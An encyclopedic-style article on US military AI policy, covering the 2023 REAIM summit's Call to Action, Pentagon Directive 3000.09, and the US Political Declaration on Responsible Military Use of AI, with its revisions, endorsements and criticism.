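# The US endorsement of the 2023 REAIM Call to Action and the US Political Declaration on military AI

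## Military AI diplomacy and US policy before the Hague summit

On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The United States endorsed the summit's outcome document, the Call to Action, and launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there. Neither document is legally binding, but diplomats and campaigners still judge US conduct by both, especially since the United States did not endorse the outcome of the 2026 REAIM summit.

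Military AI includes much more than weapons. Armed forces use it, or want to, for sorting through intelligence, planning operations, moving supplies, managing personnel and decision support, which is software that shows a commander the current situation and the available options. Decision-support software can cause harm even when no autonomous weapon is involved. If it wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter, a human crew may fire on that person as a result.

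For about ten years before the summit, diplomats discussing AI and war focused almost entirely on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, says this was because autonomous weapons remained the core technology of concern. The forum probably narrowed the discussion further. Talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and subjects such as strategic stability or the spread of the technology fit poorly within its mandate. In 2021 the Dutch parliament told its government to take a leading part in setting norms for military AI, and the government planned the Hague summit to cover the full range of uses and complement the CCW talks in Geneva.

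### The expert group in Geneva

States began meeting informally on autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. In December 2016 the convention's review conference set up a group of governmental experts, which has led the talks since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. It drafted eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's member states endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm, among other things, that autonomous weapons are fully subject to international humanitarian law, which requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

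Progress was slow after that. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, reports many working papers but no agreement on fundamentals, including what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and whether the group should aim for a treaty. The definition matters because it would determine which weapons a ban covers. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, found that international forums still had not agreed on one.

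The group met in March and May 2023, just after the summit, and states repeated old positions. Boulanin reports a strong sense of déjà vu among long-time observers. States argued again over whether to seek binding rules or voluntary measures, whether a definition must come first, whether ethics should count alongside existing law, and how central human control should be. The chair, a Brazilian ambassador, offered a working definition close to the one most people in the room already used. The group dropped it after China called it unclear and Russia said the matter needed more discussion. On prohibitions, the group finally agreed that states must not use weapons that are incapable of being used lawfully, a formula Boulanin calls rather tautological.

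### The case for a treaty and the case against

A clear majority of states wants a legally binding instrument, as do the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate one. By 2023, most states in the expert group supported a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Supporters of a treaty argue that letting machines choose human targets raises ethical problems that existing law does not address, and that voluntary texts will not restrain a state under military pressure.

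Because opponents can block a treaty in a consensus body, some of these states and groups would rather negotiate elsewhere, as governments have done before. Governments wrote the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at standalone conferences, and used the UN General Assembly to write the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. In November 2023 a General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour only on condition that the resolution name the expert group as the main forum.

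The United States opposes a binding agreement. Humanitarian law already governs every weapon, autonomous or not, so in the US view states mostly need guidance on how to apply it. In 2021 the United States suggested a non-binding code of conduct, and in May 2023 it and six other countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, proposed draft articles based on conclusions the expert group had already accepted. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament meeting in 2023 that AI could make the use of force more precise and help commanders avoid hitting civilians. If she is right, a broad prohibition could lead to the deaths of some of the people it aims to protect.

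The states that resist a treaty hold different views. In the 2023 sessions, Russia opposed even the draft's language on accountability and risk, arguing that each state should decide such matters for itself, whereas the United States was willing to write guidance.

Boulanin recounts a dispute from May 2023 over a chair's draft that asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons are sufficiently predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The United States and Britain were among the strongest opponents, although both had already adopted similar principles at home. They objected that humanitarian law contains no such requirements. Austria and Mexico answered that existing law should not be used as an argument against new law, since the CCW exists to develop the law. The United States therefore accepted traceability as a standard for its own forces but did not want other states to be able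 to claim it as a legal duty.

### The US responsible AI approach

The domestic standards in question grew out of the Defense Department's AI strategy of 2018. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which apply to all its uses and not only to weapons:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
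- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the people concerned understand the technology, and can audit its data, methods and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has a well-defined use, and the department tests it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

A memorandum followed in 2021 and an implementation plan in June 2022. NATO adopted its own principles in October 2021, which *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes as substantially similar to the American ones. By the summit, the United States had a responsible AI approach it could offer to others. It would govern military AI through good practice and existing law, without new prohibitions. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who spoke for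 the United States in The Hague, called the attitude behind this approach "responsible speed".

Principles worded this loosely ("appropriate", "deliberate steps") depend heavily on the officials who apply them. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), a congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

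### Directive 3000.09

The department has a stricter directive for weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in November 2012 and updated on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than requiring a human decision on every shot. An operator may activate a weapon that then selects its own targets, provided that the design, the training and the plan for its use leave enough room for judgment.

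The main safeguard is a pair of senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

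At the first review, officials check that the weapon is designed to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for input. They also check that both the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They look for a preliminary legal review, a plan for realistic testing, and plans to keep any AI in line with the five ethical principles. To pass the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, taking an adversary's countermeasures into account, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand, and lawyers must have finished their review.

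Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews because an operator has chosen the targets. Under the directive, the operator must select a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and naming a model of tank is not enough. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment are also exempt, as are non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical force. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

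The document defines "minimising" failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The term does not mean reducing risk as far as possible, which a military could do by never firing.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. The revision added the ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a new working group to support the reviews. The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system, so much of the intelligence and decision-support software described above falls under the ethical principles alone.

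Its future is unsettled. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year. The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that respect the chain of command. It does not specify whether to keep the two reviews and the human judgment standard. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would balance rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries might manipulate autonomous weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians.

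Outside analysts have mostly argued about definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from late July, recommends tightening the existing ones. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring some decision-support software under weapons rules. The 90-day period ended on 3 September 2026. It is uncertain whether the department has issued the update, and the January 2023 version is the latest confirmed one.

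### Political commitments and treaties

The directive binds the US military because the department's leadership issued it, and the same leadership can rewrite it. In The Hague, the United States endorsed a political commitment, which is a public promise by a state that creates no obligation under international law.

A state joins a treaty by consenting to be bound, usually by signing and then ratifying it. For the United States, ratification normally requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A state joins a political commitment when its government publicly endorses the text, which requires no legislative vote, and a later government can drop the commitment just as easily.

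Treaties and political commitments differ most in what happens when a state ignores them. A state that breaches a treaty violates international law, so other states can demand that it stop and make reparation, and can sometimes take it to court. If a state disregards a political commitment, other states can do little more than criticise it. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, point out that some states endorse norms for the sake of reputation, or for a seat in the discussion, without changing their behaviour. Others interpret a norm so broadly that almost any conduct fits. Existing law still applies, however. A state that attacks civilians with an AI-guided weapon violates humanitarian law whether or not it has endorsed anything about AI.

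Governments adopt such texts partly for speed and flexibility, since they can agree on good practice before they agree on definitions and can revise it as the technology changes. Sweijs and Romansky add that states take on voluntary norms out of moral conviction, to protect an advantage, or to keep a rivalry stable. They draw on the political scientist Martha Finnemore's account of how norms spread, in which a few states promote an idea, others follow once enough important states have accepted it, and in time it becomes habit and perhaps law. On that account, an early text favours whoever writes it, because the first promoters frame the question for everyone who joins later.

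The same paper lists three conditions that help a norm take hold: states must be willing to adopt it, outsiders must be able to verify compliance, and there must be some way to enforce it. Compliance is hard to verify for military AI. An outsider can count missiles in a silo, but can hardly tell from a distance how thoroughly an army tested its targeting software or how well it trained the operators. Inspecting the systems themselves might settle such questions, but secrecy makes governments unlikely to allow it.

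## What the Call to Action says and what the United States endorsed

The Dutch government counted about 2,000 delegates at the Hague summit, from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Preparations had begun in 2022, when Dutch diplomats presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly. They then consulted states region by region, met with industry and held an expert workshop. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the event ran on two tracks. The public could attend about 25 panels, where speakers mostly discussed how people and AI systems should work together and how to put existing principles into practice. On the second day, 80 states met behind closed doors, and many sent ministers. The organisers had not invited Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. Ukraine did not attend either.

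The Dutch hosts wanted governments to treat military AI as an urgent political matter. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra (2023), recalled that states had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone deployed them, and said that governments now stood at a similar moment. The defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, stressed AI's benefits, saying it would simplify logistics, speed up decisions and help limit casualties. Hoekstra's comparison with lasers suggests a ban, but the states in The Hague did not agree to one.

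Bonnie Jenkins gave the American keynote on 16 February. She used "responsible speed" to mean that a military seeking the benefits of AI must also attend to safe and responsible behaviour, consistent with the law of war and international humanitarian law. C4ISRNET's *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* quotes her as saying there was an obligation to create "strong norms of responsible behavior", while keeping in mind that military uses of AI would change in the coming years. Such change is a reason to prefer texts that governments can easily revise. Jenkins used the occasion to launch the Political Declaration, and said the United States was open to engagement with any country interested in joining.

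### The endorsing states

Press and legal accounts differ on how many states endorsed the Call to Action. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, wrote for Reuters that more than 60 countries had signed. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) and Courthouse News put the number at 60, while legal commentators say 57. The best evidence available is the Government of the Netherlands' (2023) country list, which has 57 entries. One of them is Palestine, which the United States does not recognise as a state. The list is dated 21 February, and the reporters were writing on or just after the closing day, so they may have had a provisional or rounded figure. Reuters also used "more than 60" for the countries in the closing photograph.

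The endorsing states include the United States, China, Britain and France, all the permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa took part in the summit but did not endorse. Austria and the Philippines did not endorse either. The Philippine delegate at the ministerial round table had called for stronger international rules and human control, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Calls for More Rules, Human Control at Military AI Summit* (2023).

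Courthouse News reported at the time that the reasons for these absences were unclear. A government's support for a treaty does not reliably show whether it found the Call to Action too weak to endorse. Chile, which had proposed treaty negotiations together with Austria and Brazil, endorsed it.

The head of China's delegation, Ambassador Tan Jian, urged governments to take the issue of military AI to the United Nations and not to pursue "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported. China had already submitted two position papers to the UN, one on regulating military AI and one on AI ethics, according to SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. China endorsed the Call to Action even though the document does not mention the UN, China's preferred forum. Its preference has not changed since. In June 2026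 its disarmament ambassador presented proposals on military AI at a UN meeting, as Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) records.

The shared endorsement did little to build trust between the United States and China. In written answers to a journalist two weeks after the summit, the US State Department (2023) contrasted American openness about military AI with "the opaque policies of Russia and China".

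### The 25 paragraphs

The REAIM Call to Action is four pages long. In a short preamble, the endorsers welcome the opportunities of AI and list worldwide concerns about it (unreliable systems, the role of humans, unclear liability, unintended escalation). They also stress that armed forces must use AI in full accordance with their international legal obligations. The next sixteen paragraphs set out points the endorsers jointly recognise, and nine more follow under the heading "Our call to action".

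Seven of the first sixteen paragraphs open with "We recognise". In the others, the endorsers acknowledge, note, stress, affirm or see a need. A few paragraphs come closer to setting a standard. Under paragraph 10, armed forces should collect, use, share and delete data in line with international law, and should have controls on its quality from the design phase onwards. Under paragraph 13, personnel who use an AI system should sufficiently understand its characteristics and limits, including possible biases in its data. No endorser commits to meeting either standard by a set date.

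The nine paragraphs of the call itself are mostly invitations, and many of them go to people outside government:

| Paragraph | Addressee | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The endorsers and all stakeholders | Continue the global dialogue; contribute to security and stability in accordance with international law |
| 18 | States | Build knowledge through research and training; share good practices |
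| 19 | States | Develop national frameworks, strategies and principles |
| 20 | None in particular | A welcome for initiatives that promote responsible military AI |
| 21 | Universities and think tanks | Do more research, especially on how soldiers and machines work together |
| 22 | Universities and think tanks | Propose methods and practical solutions |
| 23 | Companies | Promote responsible use and share good practices, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy |
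| 24 | All stakeholders | Discuss best practices across disciplines |
| 25 | All stakeholders | Join the Call to Action |

The endorsers address states in particular only in paragraphs 18 and 19. Paragraphs 6 and 17 come closest to promises, because there the endorsers describe their own future conduct. In paragraph 6 they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. In paragraph 17 they declare themselves "committed to continuing the global dialogue" on responsible military AI. A government can decline an invitation without breaking its word, so others can most fairly judge an endorsing state by these two passages.

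### What the text asked of the United States

The United States already had most of what the Call to Action recommends. The exceptions concern its dealings with other countries.

In paragraph 6, the endorsers promised only to work to ensure human responsibility, though Courthouse News reported the paragraph as a call "to ensure" it. The paragraph concerns who is accountable for a decision rather than who makes it, so a commander can be accountable for a strike that software largely determined. It also doesn't specify which human is responsible. Ukrainian troops were by then using a mobile application that draws on satellite images and other information to help them fire at particular Russian targets. If such a tool marks the wrong building, the soldier, the commander and the developer might each blame the others, and paragraph 6 doesn't establish which of them is responsible. The paragraph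 added nothing within the United States, because the Defense Department's ethical principles already made personnel responsible.

Paragraph 8 is the part of the Call to Action closest to Jenkins's "responsible speed". The endorsers recognise that a military that adopts AI too late may find itself at a disadvantage, and that one that adopts it too early, "without sufficient research, testing and assurance", may cause inadvertent harm. They do not rank the two dangers, so governments can cite the paragraph in support of either speed or caution. China's acceptance of this wording is a little surprising, since the fear of falling behind drives states to seek the kind of advantage Tan Jian warned against. The United States already had stricter testing rules for its weapons. The paragraph's one practical suggestion is that states share more of what they have learnt about reducing risk, and a country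 with long experience of testing could contribute more than most.

In paragraph 12, the Call to Action stresses "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This qualification may be a warning that a tired operator with little time will approve whatever the screen shows, so that human approval alone is not a sufficient safeguard. Or it may be an allowance for systems that have to act faster than people can, such as defences against incoming missiles. Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, told the summit that "the human always has to make the decision" and then that "there are exceptions". US policy fits the second reading, because Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised missile defences from its senior reviews. Under the first reading, the United States would have had to do more, especially about decision-support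 software, which the directive does not cover.

Paragraph 19 of the Call to Action invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. The United States already had all three when it endorsed the Call, and Britain and France had national policies too. The request was aimed at states that had yet to write a policy. The paragraph does not specify what a framework should contain or whether a government should publish it, follow it or keep it. A later administration could withdraw every American policy on the subject without contradicting the wording of paragraph 19, though this would be hard to reconcile with its spirit.

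The new commitments the United States made in The Hague were therefore mostly diplomatic. It committed to continuing an inclusive global dialogue and supported exchanges of good practice that could benefit all states, "especially developing countries". These parts of the Call to Action make the US refusal to endorse the 2026 summit's outcome awkward, although a state can stay in a dialogue without endorsing every document it produces.

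### What the text leaves out

The Call to Action does not define AI. That made agreement easier, but it leaves each government to decide which of its systems the text covers. An older targeting program with hand-written rules might count as AI in one country but not in another.

The document does not contain the word "weapon", so it has no rule on autonomous or nuclear weapons, although the United States, Britain and France had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

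The Call to Action does not name international humanitarian law. It refers to "international law" and "international legal obligations", and paragraph 2 mentions harm to "civilians and civilian objects", a phrase from humanitarian law. American reluctance probably does not explain the omission, because Jenkins named that body of law in her speech and US diplomats in Geneva wanted to build on it. The omission does not release anyone from existing duties, but it leaves the text without guidance on how an army using AI should meet them.

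The document also contains no reporting duty, deadline, follow-up body or means of enforcement. The lack of a reporting duty matters more than the lack of enforcement. A political commitment could hardly have included enforcement, but governments can agree in a non-binding text to publish their progress.

### Criticism at the time

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that the Call to Action would let states develop military AI "in any way they see fit" as long as they could call it responsible. "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" she asked. She told Courthouse News that the text also added language that obscured the way to a binding agreement. If she is right, the Call to Action could hinder a treaty, because governments could point to it whenever someone asked for one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the summit's commitments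 weak and lacking in political vision. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who spoke at the summit, asked whether the responsible AI approach would inevitably fail to prevent unethical uses.

Sterling reported that other critics faulted the statement for not addressing AI-guided drones, weapons that could kill with no human intervention, or the risk that an AI might escalate a conflict. The preamble does list escalation among the world's concerns, but none of the 25 paragraphs contains a measure against it.

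Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, thought the effort worthy but criticised its execution. The governments knew that a second summit would follow in South Korea, so Teeratanabodee argued that they could have asked each supporter for a national roadmap and checked progress there. Teeratanabodee also objected that they treated all military uses of AI alike, though autonomous weapons and supply software need different frameworks, and that they stressed involving companies and civil society but drafted the document without either. The Dutch consultations before the summit partly answer this last criticism, but consulting a company is not the same as letting it negotiate the wording. The roadmap proposal is the most useful of the three points because it would have taken little effort and required no treaty.

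Lauren Sanders of the University of Queensland was sceptical of a treaty because the technology moves quickly, treaties are hard to update, and the same software can serve civilian and military purposes. To show how readily AI moves between uses, Courthouse News mentioned a Japanese system built to sort pastries, which developers adapted within a few years to identify cancer cells. Sanders thought that other restrictions, including export controls, might be more effective. Her argument is stronger against a treaty on AI in general than against a rule on how an army may use a weapon, whatever software it contains.

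The text is modest, and its main merit is that both the United States and China accepted it. Just Security found it unspecific and cautious but politically significant, because it united a considerable group of states and kept the subject on the international agenda. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts the summit among the events of 2023 that ended the Geneva forum's monopoly on diplomatic talks about military AI. This defence is fair, but the two rivals agreed on very little that either would have found difficult, India and Israel did not accept even so modest a text, and China endorsed neither of the later summits' outcome documents.

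### The Global Commission

The Dutch government also announced an expert body in The Hague, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Its tasks were to raise awareness, clarify how to define AI in the military domain, determine how armed forces and companies can develop and deploy it responsibly, and set out the conditions for governing it effectively. The first two tasks follow closely from the Call to Action, which does not define military AI and acknowledges in paragraph 3 that its endorsers "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what the technology will bring.

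The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, served as the commission's secretariat. The commissioners met through 2024 and 2025 and published their conclusions in September 2025 in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a strategic guidance report on the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI. According to the centre, they had spent 18 months looking for practical options that cover a system's whole life, from development to use. The commissioners and the Dutch government then presented the report at a side event of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, gave opening remarks.

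## The US Political Declaration launched at the summit

The Call to Action left each government to work out what responsible use of military AI involves. On 16 February 2023, the United States endorsed that text and published its own, more specific Political Declaration, which contained twelve statements on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use AI. A State Department spokesman described the Declaration as the start of "building international consensus around responsible behavior", according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

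The United States had practical reasons to want a second text. The Call to Action is addressed to companies and universities as well as governments, and says little about what an army should do. The Pentagon already had detailed policies, and Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, describes the Declaration's first draft as essentially a restatement of them. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), Mallory Stewart of the State Department later stressed a different advantage, which is that the Declaration lets governments discuss military uses in private, while REAIM includes activists.

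The treaty debate in Geneva probably also influenced the US initiative. *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (Shannon Bugos, Arms Control Association, 2023) traced the initiative to the CCW expert group, where many states wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons. The declaration gave the United States a voluntary alternative to offer them.

No other state publicly endorsed the February version, and by October the United States still had not announced any endorsers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. Lauren Kahn, a researcher who praised the text at its launch, had warned that it would need a broader coalition than NATO and America's closest intelligence partners, as DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported. American officials renegotiated the wording with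 other governments and in November 2023 issued a version with ten measures, lettered A to J, and six commitments.

### The ten measures

The measures apply to all "military AI capabilities", a term that covers weapons, intelligence, decision support, recruitment and payroll. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains the Declaration's wording paragraph by paragraph. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They wrote to promote the text, so their commentary is good evidence of what the American drafters meant and weaker evidence of how other governments read it.

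Paragraphs A to C concern law and oversight. Under A, states should make sure their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. Under B, they should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI consistent with their "respective obligations" under international law. The word "respective" is there because states have joined different treaties. Legal reviews are only an example, and Steene and Jenks also mention training in the law of armed conflict and systems for reporting violations. The February text used the more demanding word "effective" instead of "appropriate". But under the November version of B, states should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, which, according to the commentary, means protection beyond what the law requires.

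Under C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", a term the Declaration does not define. Steene and Jenks offer the two reviews in Directive 3000.09 as a model. They also point out that C does not cover use, which falls under B, E and G, so an official who clears a system for service doesn't have to approve each operation.

Paragraph D, on bias, comes almost word for word from existing policy. The Pentagon's ethical principles and the February text both refer to "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias. The November text changed this to "proactive steps". Depp takes the change to mean that states should fix bias before it appears. But NATO's AI principles already used "proactive", so the allies may have preferred their own wording.

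The other two qualifiers in D, "unintended" and "minimize", have a clearer purpose. Steene and Jenks defend "unintended" with the example of software that screens soldiers for promotion, which an army might deliberately set to favour people with language skills or air defence experience. They defend "minimize" by arguing that nobody can eliminate unintended bias entirely. Both points are reasonable, but D does not specify how much remaining bias is too much.

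Under E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care". The word "relevant" reflects that different people build, field and operate a system. To explain "appropriate care", the commentary cites a 2022 Pentagon strategy, which describes it as considering and reducing risks from the outset while still developing AI at the pace the department needs. The February text had added "including appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase close to the central standard of Directive 3000.09. The November text omits this phrase, and neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks explain why.

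Paragraph F extends the Pentagon's principle of traceability. A state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind its military AI. The February text required only that these be auditable, and Depp considers the added transparency a gain for accountability. But this accountability is purely internal, as Steene and Jenks state explicitly that paragraph F gives outsiders no right to see any of this material. That is consistent with the US refusal in Geneva to let traceability become a legal duty.

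Under G, states should train the people who use AI or approve its use to understand what it can and cannot do. The November version adds a warning about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking it through.

Paragraphs H and I follow the Pentagon's principle of reliability. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the state should test it for those uses throughout its life. Stewart told Breaking Defense that defining a use sounds basic but is easy to get wrong, and mentioned lawyers who had used ChatGPT to write briefs that cited invented cases. The testing should be both "appropriate" and "rigorous", which Steene and Jenks take to mean that tests should be harder when the consequences of failure are worse. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state should monitor it to check that critical safety features have not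 deteriorated.

Testing the software alone may not be enough. A REAIM workshop summary, *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), notes that operators consistently surprise designers by how they use equipment, or by not using it at all. It recommends giving the human side more attention in testing. Paragraph I does not mention operators, so a state could test the software thoroughly without ever testing how tired officers behave with it.

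Paragraph J covers safeguards against failure and corresponds to the Pentagon's "governable" principle. In the February version, states were to design systems that could detect unintended consequences and that people could disengage or deactivate. In the November version, these abilities became examples of "appropriate safeguards", so being able to deactivate a system is one option among several. Steene and Jenks would match the safeguard to the possible harm. They give the example of using software, which reacts faster than a person could, to destroy a space rocket that has gone off course.

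The measures all use "should", but the commitments that follow them use "will". Endorsing states promise to implement the measures, publicise their commitment, release "appropriate information" about implementation, and continue discussions with one another. They also promise to support other efforts towards responsible use and to promote the measures abroad. These commitments are considerably firmer than the invitations in the Call to Action.

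### The nuclear clause and other deletions

The largest change between the two versions concerns nuclear weapons. Under the second statement of the February version, as reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states should keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

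The word "informing" extended the clause to the warnings that leaders receive as well as the order to fire. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned, and he held back the report. A rule limited to the launch decision would not have required a human in Petrov's position.

Depp writes that the clause was removed because many signatories thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, give the same reason but cite only Depp, and Steene and Jenks do not discuss the clause. The explanation therefore rests on one analyst, who does not name the reluctant states. It is plausible, because a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may not want to endorse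 rules for using them. But more than 60 states, most of them without nuclear weapons, accepted almost the same sentence in the Blueprint for Action in September 2024, so the objection was either less widespread than Depp suggests or had faded by then.

The deletion did not change American policy. The United States, Britain and France had already made the promise jointly in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, Fox News reported. President Biden and President Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons that November. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The main practical loss may concern Israel, which is widely presumed to have nuclear weapons. Its later endorsement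 of the revised Declaration did not commit it to human control over their use.

Depp considers every other change an improvement or exceedingly minor. That is fair for F and G, but harder to accept for E, which no longer refers to human judgment, and J, which has weaker wording. The November text also drops the February text's request that endorsing states discuss how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI. Depp also wrongly thinks the revision abandoned the promise to continue discussions, which the negotiators moved from the list of measures to the commitments at the end.

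### A hypothetical targeting tool

Suppose an army wants a program that recommends targets. The program combines drone video with intercepted radio signals and gives a commander a ranked list of vehicles and buildings that it classifies as military. The commander decides which to attack.

If the state had endorsed the November text, it would first need to turn the measures into rules for its own forces (A). Its lawyers might then review whether commanders could use the list within the state's legal obligations, and planners would consider whether the program could also mark hospitals and schools to avoid (B). Because a mistake could kill many people, the state could hardly deny that this was a high-consequence application, so senior officials would oversee its development and deployment (C).

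Engineers would check the data for bias (D). A program trained on footage from a war in which fighters drove white pickups might classify farmers in white pickups as fighters. The people building and using the program would have to take appropriate care (E), and the developers would keep records that the army's own auditors could follow (F). The commander would learn where the program tends to fail and how tempting it is to approve whatever appears at the top of the list (G).

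The state would also have to define the program's use, for instance as finding armoured vehicles in open country (H), and test how well it does that (I). If the army later wanted to use the program in a city, the state would have to write a new definition and run new tests. Finally, the state would need suitable safeguards, such as a way to notice that the recommendations had become unreliable and to take the program out of service (J).

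The Declaration would still leave the state a great deal of freedom. No measure sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for the commander to examine each target. The state could keep the test results secret. It could even connect the program to a weapon that attacks without further approval, provided it reviewed and tested this as a new use, because the Declaration does not prohibit any type of weapon. Under humanitarian law, however, a commander who approved targets without any real effort to check them, or who attacked despite expecting excessive civilian deaths, would be acting unlawfully whatever the program recommended.

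### Endorsements and the 2024 plenary

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the revised text, though Depp counts 31. On 13 November, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined the United States. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), from the Pentagon's news service, soon put the total at 47. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (January 2024) cites a Pentagon official who put it at 51, including the United States.

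By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration. Palayer and Bruun, citing the State Department's page, give 58 for the end of that year, the last precise figure from an official list. This is consistent with two approximate figures from late 2024. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said "almost 60" in October, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) gives approximately 60 for November. Neither Russia nor China had endorsed the declaration.

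More than half of the early endorsers were European, but they also included Libya, Singapore and the Dominican Republic. Norway, a NATO ally, and the Philippines, where the United States hopes to base autonomous systems, had still not endorsed the Declaration in March 2024. Later endorsers included Ukraine, Ethiopia and Israel, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Israel and Austria endorsed the Declaration after declining to endorse the Call to Action, so the Declaration, though more detailed, was not simply harder to accept.

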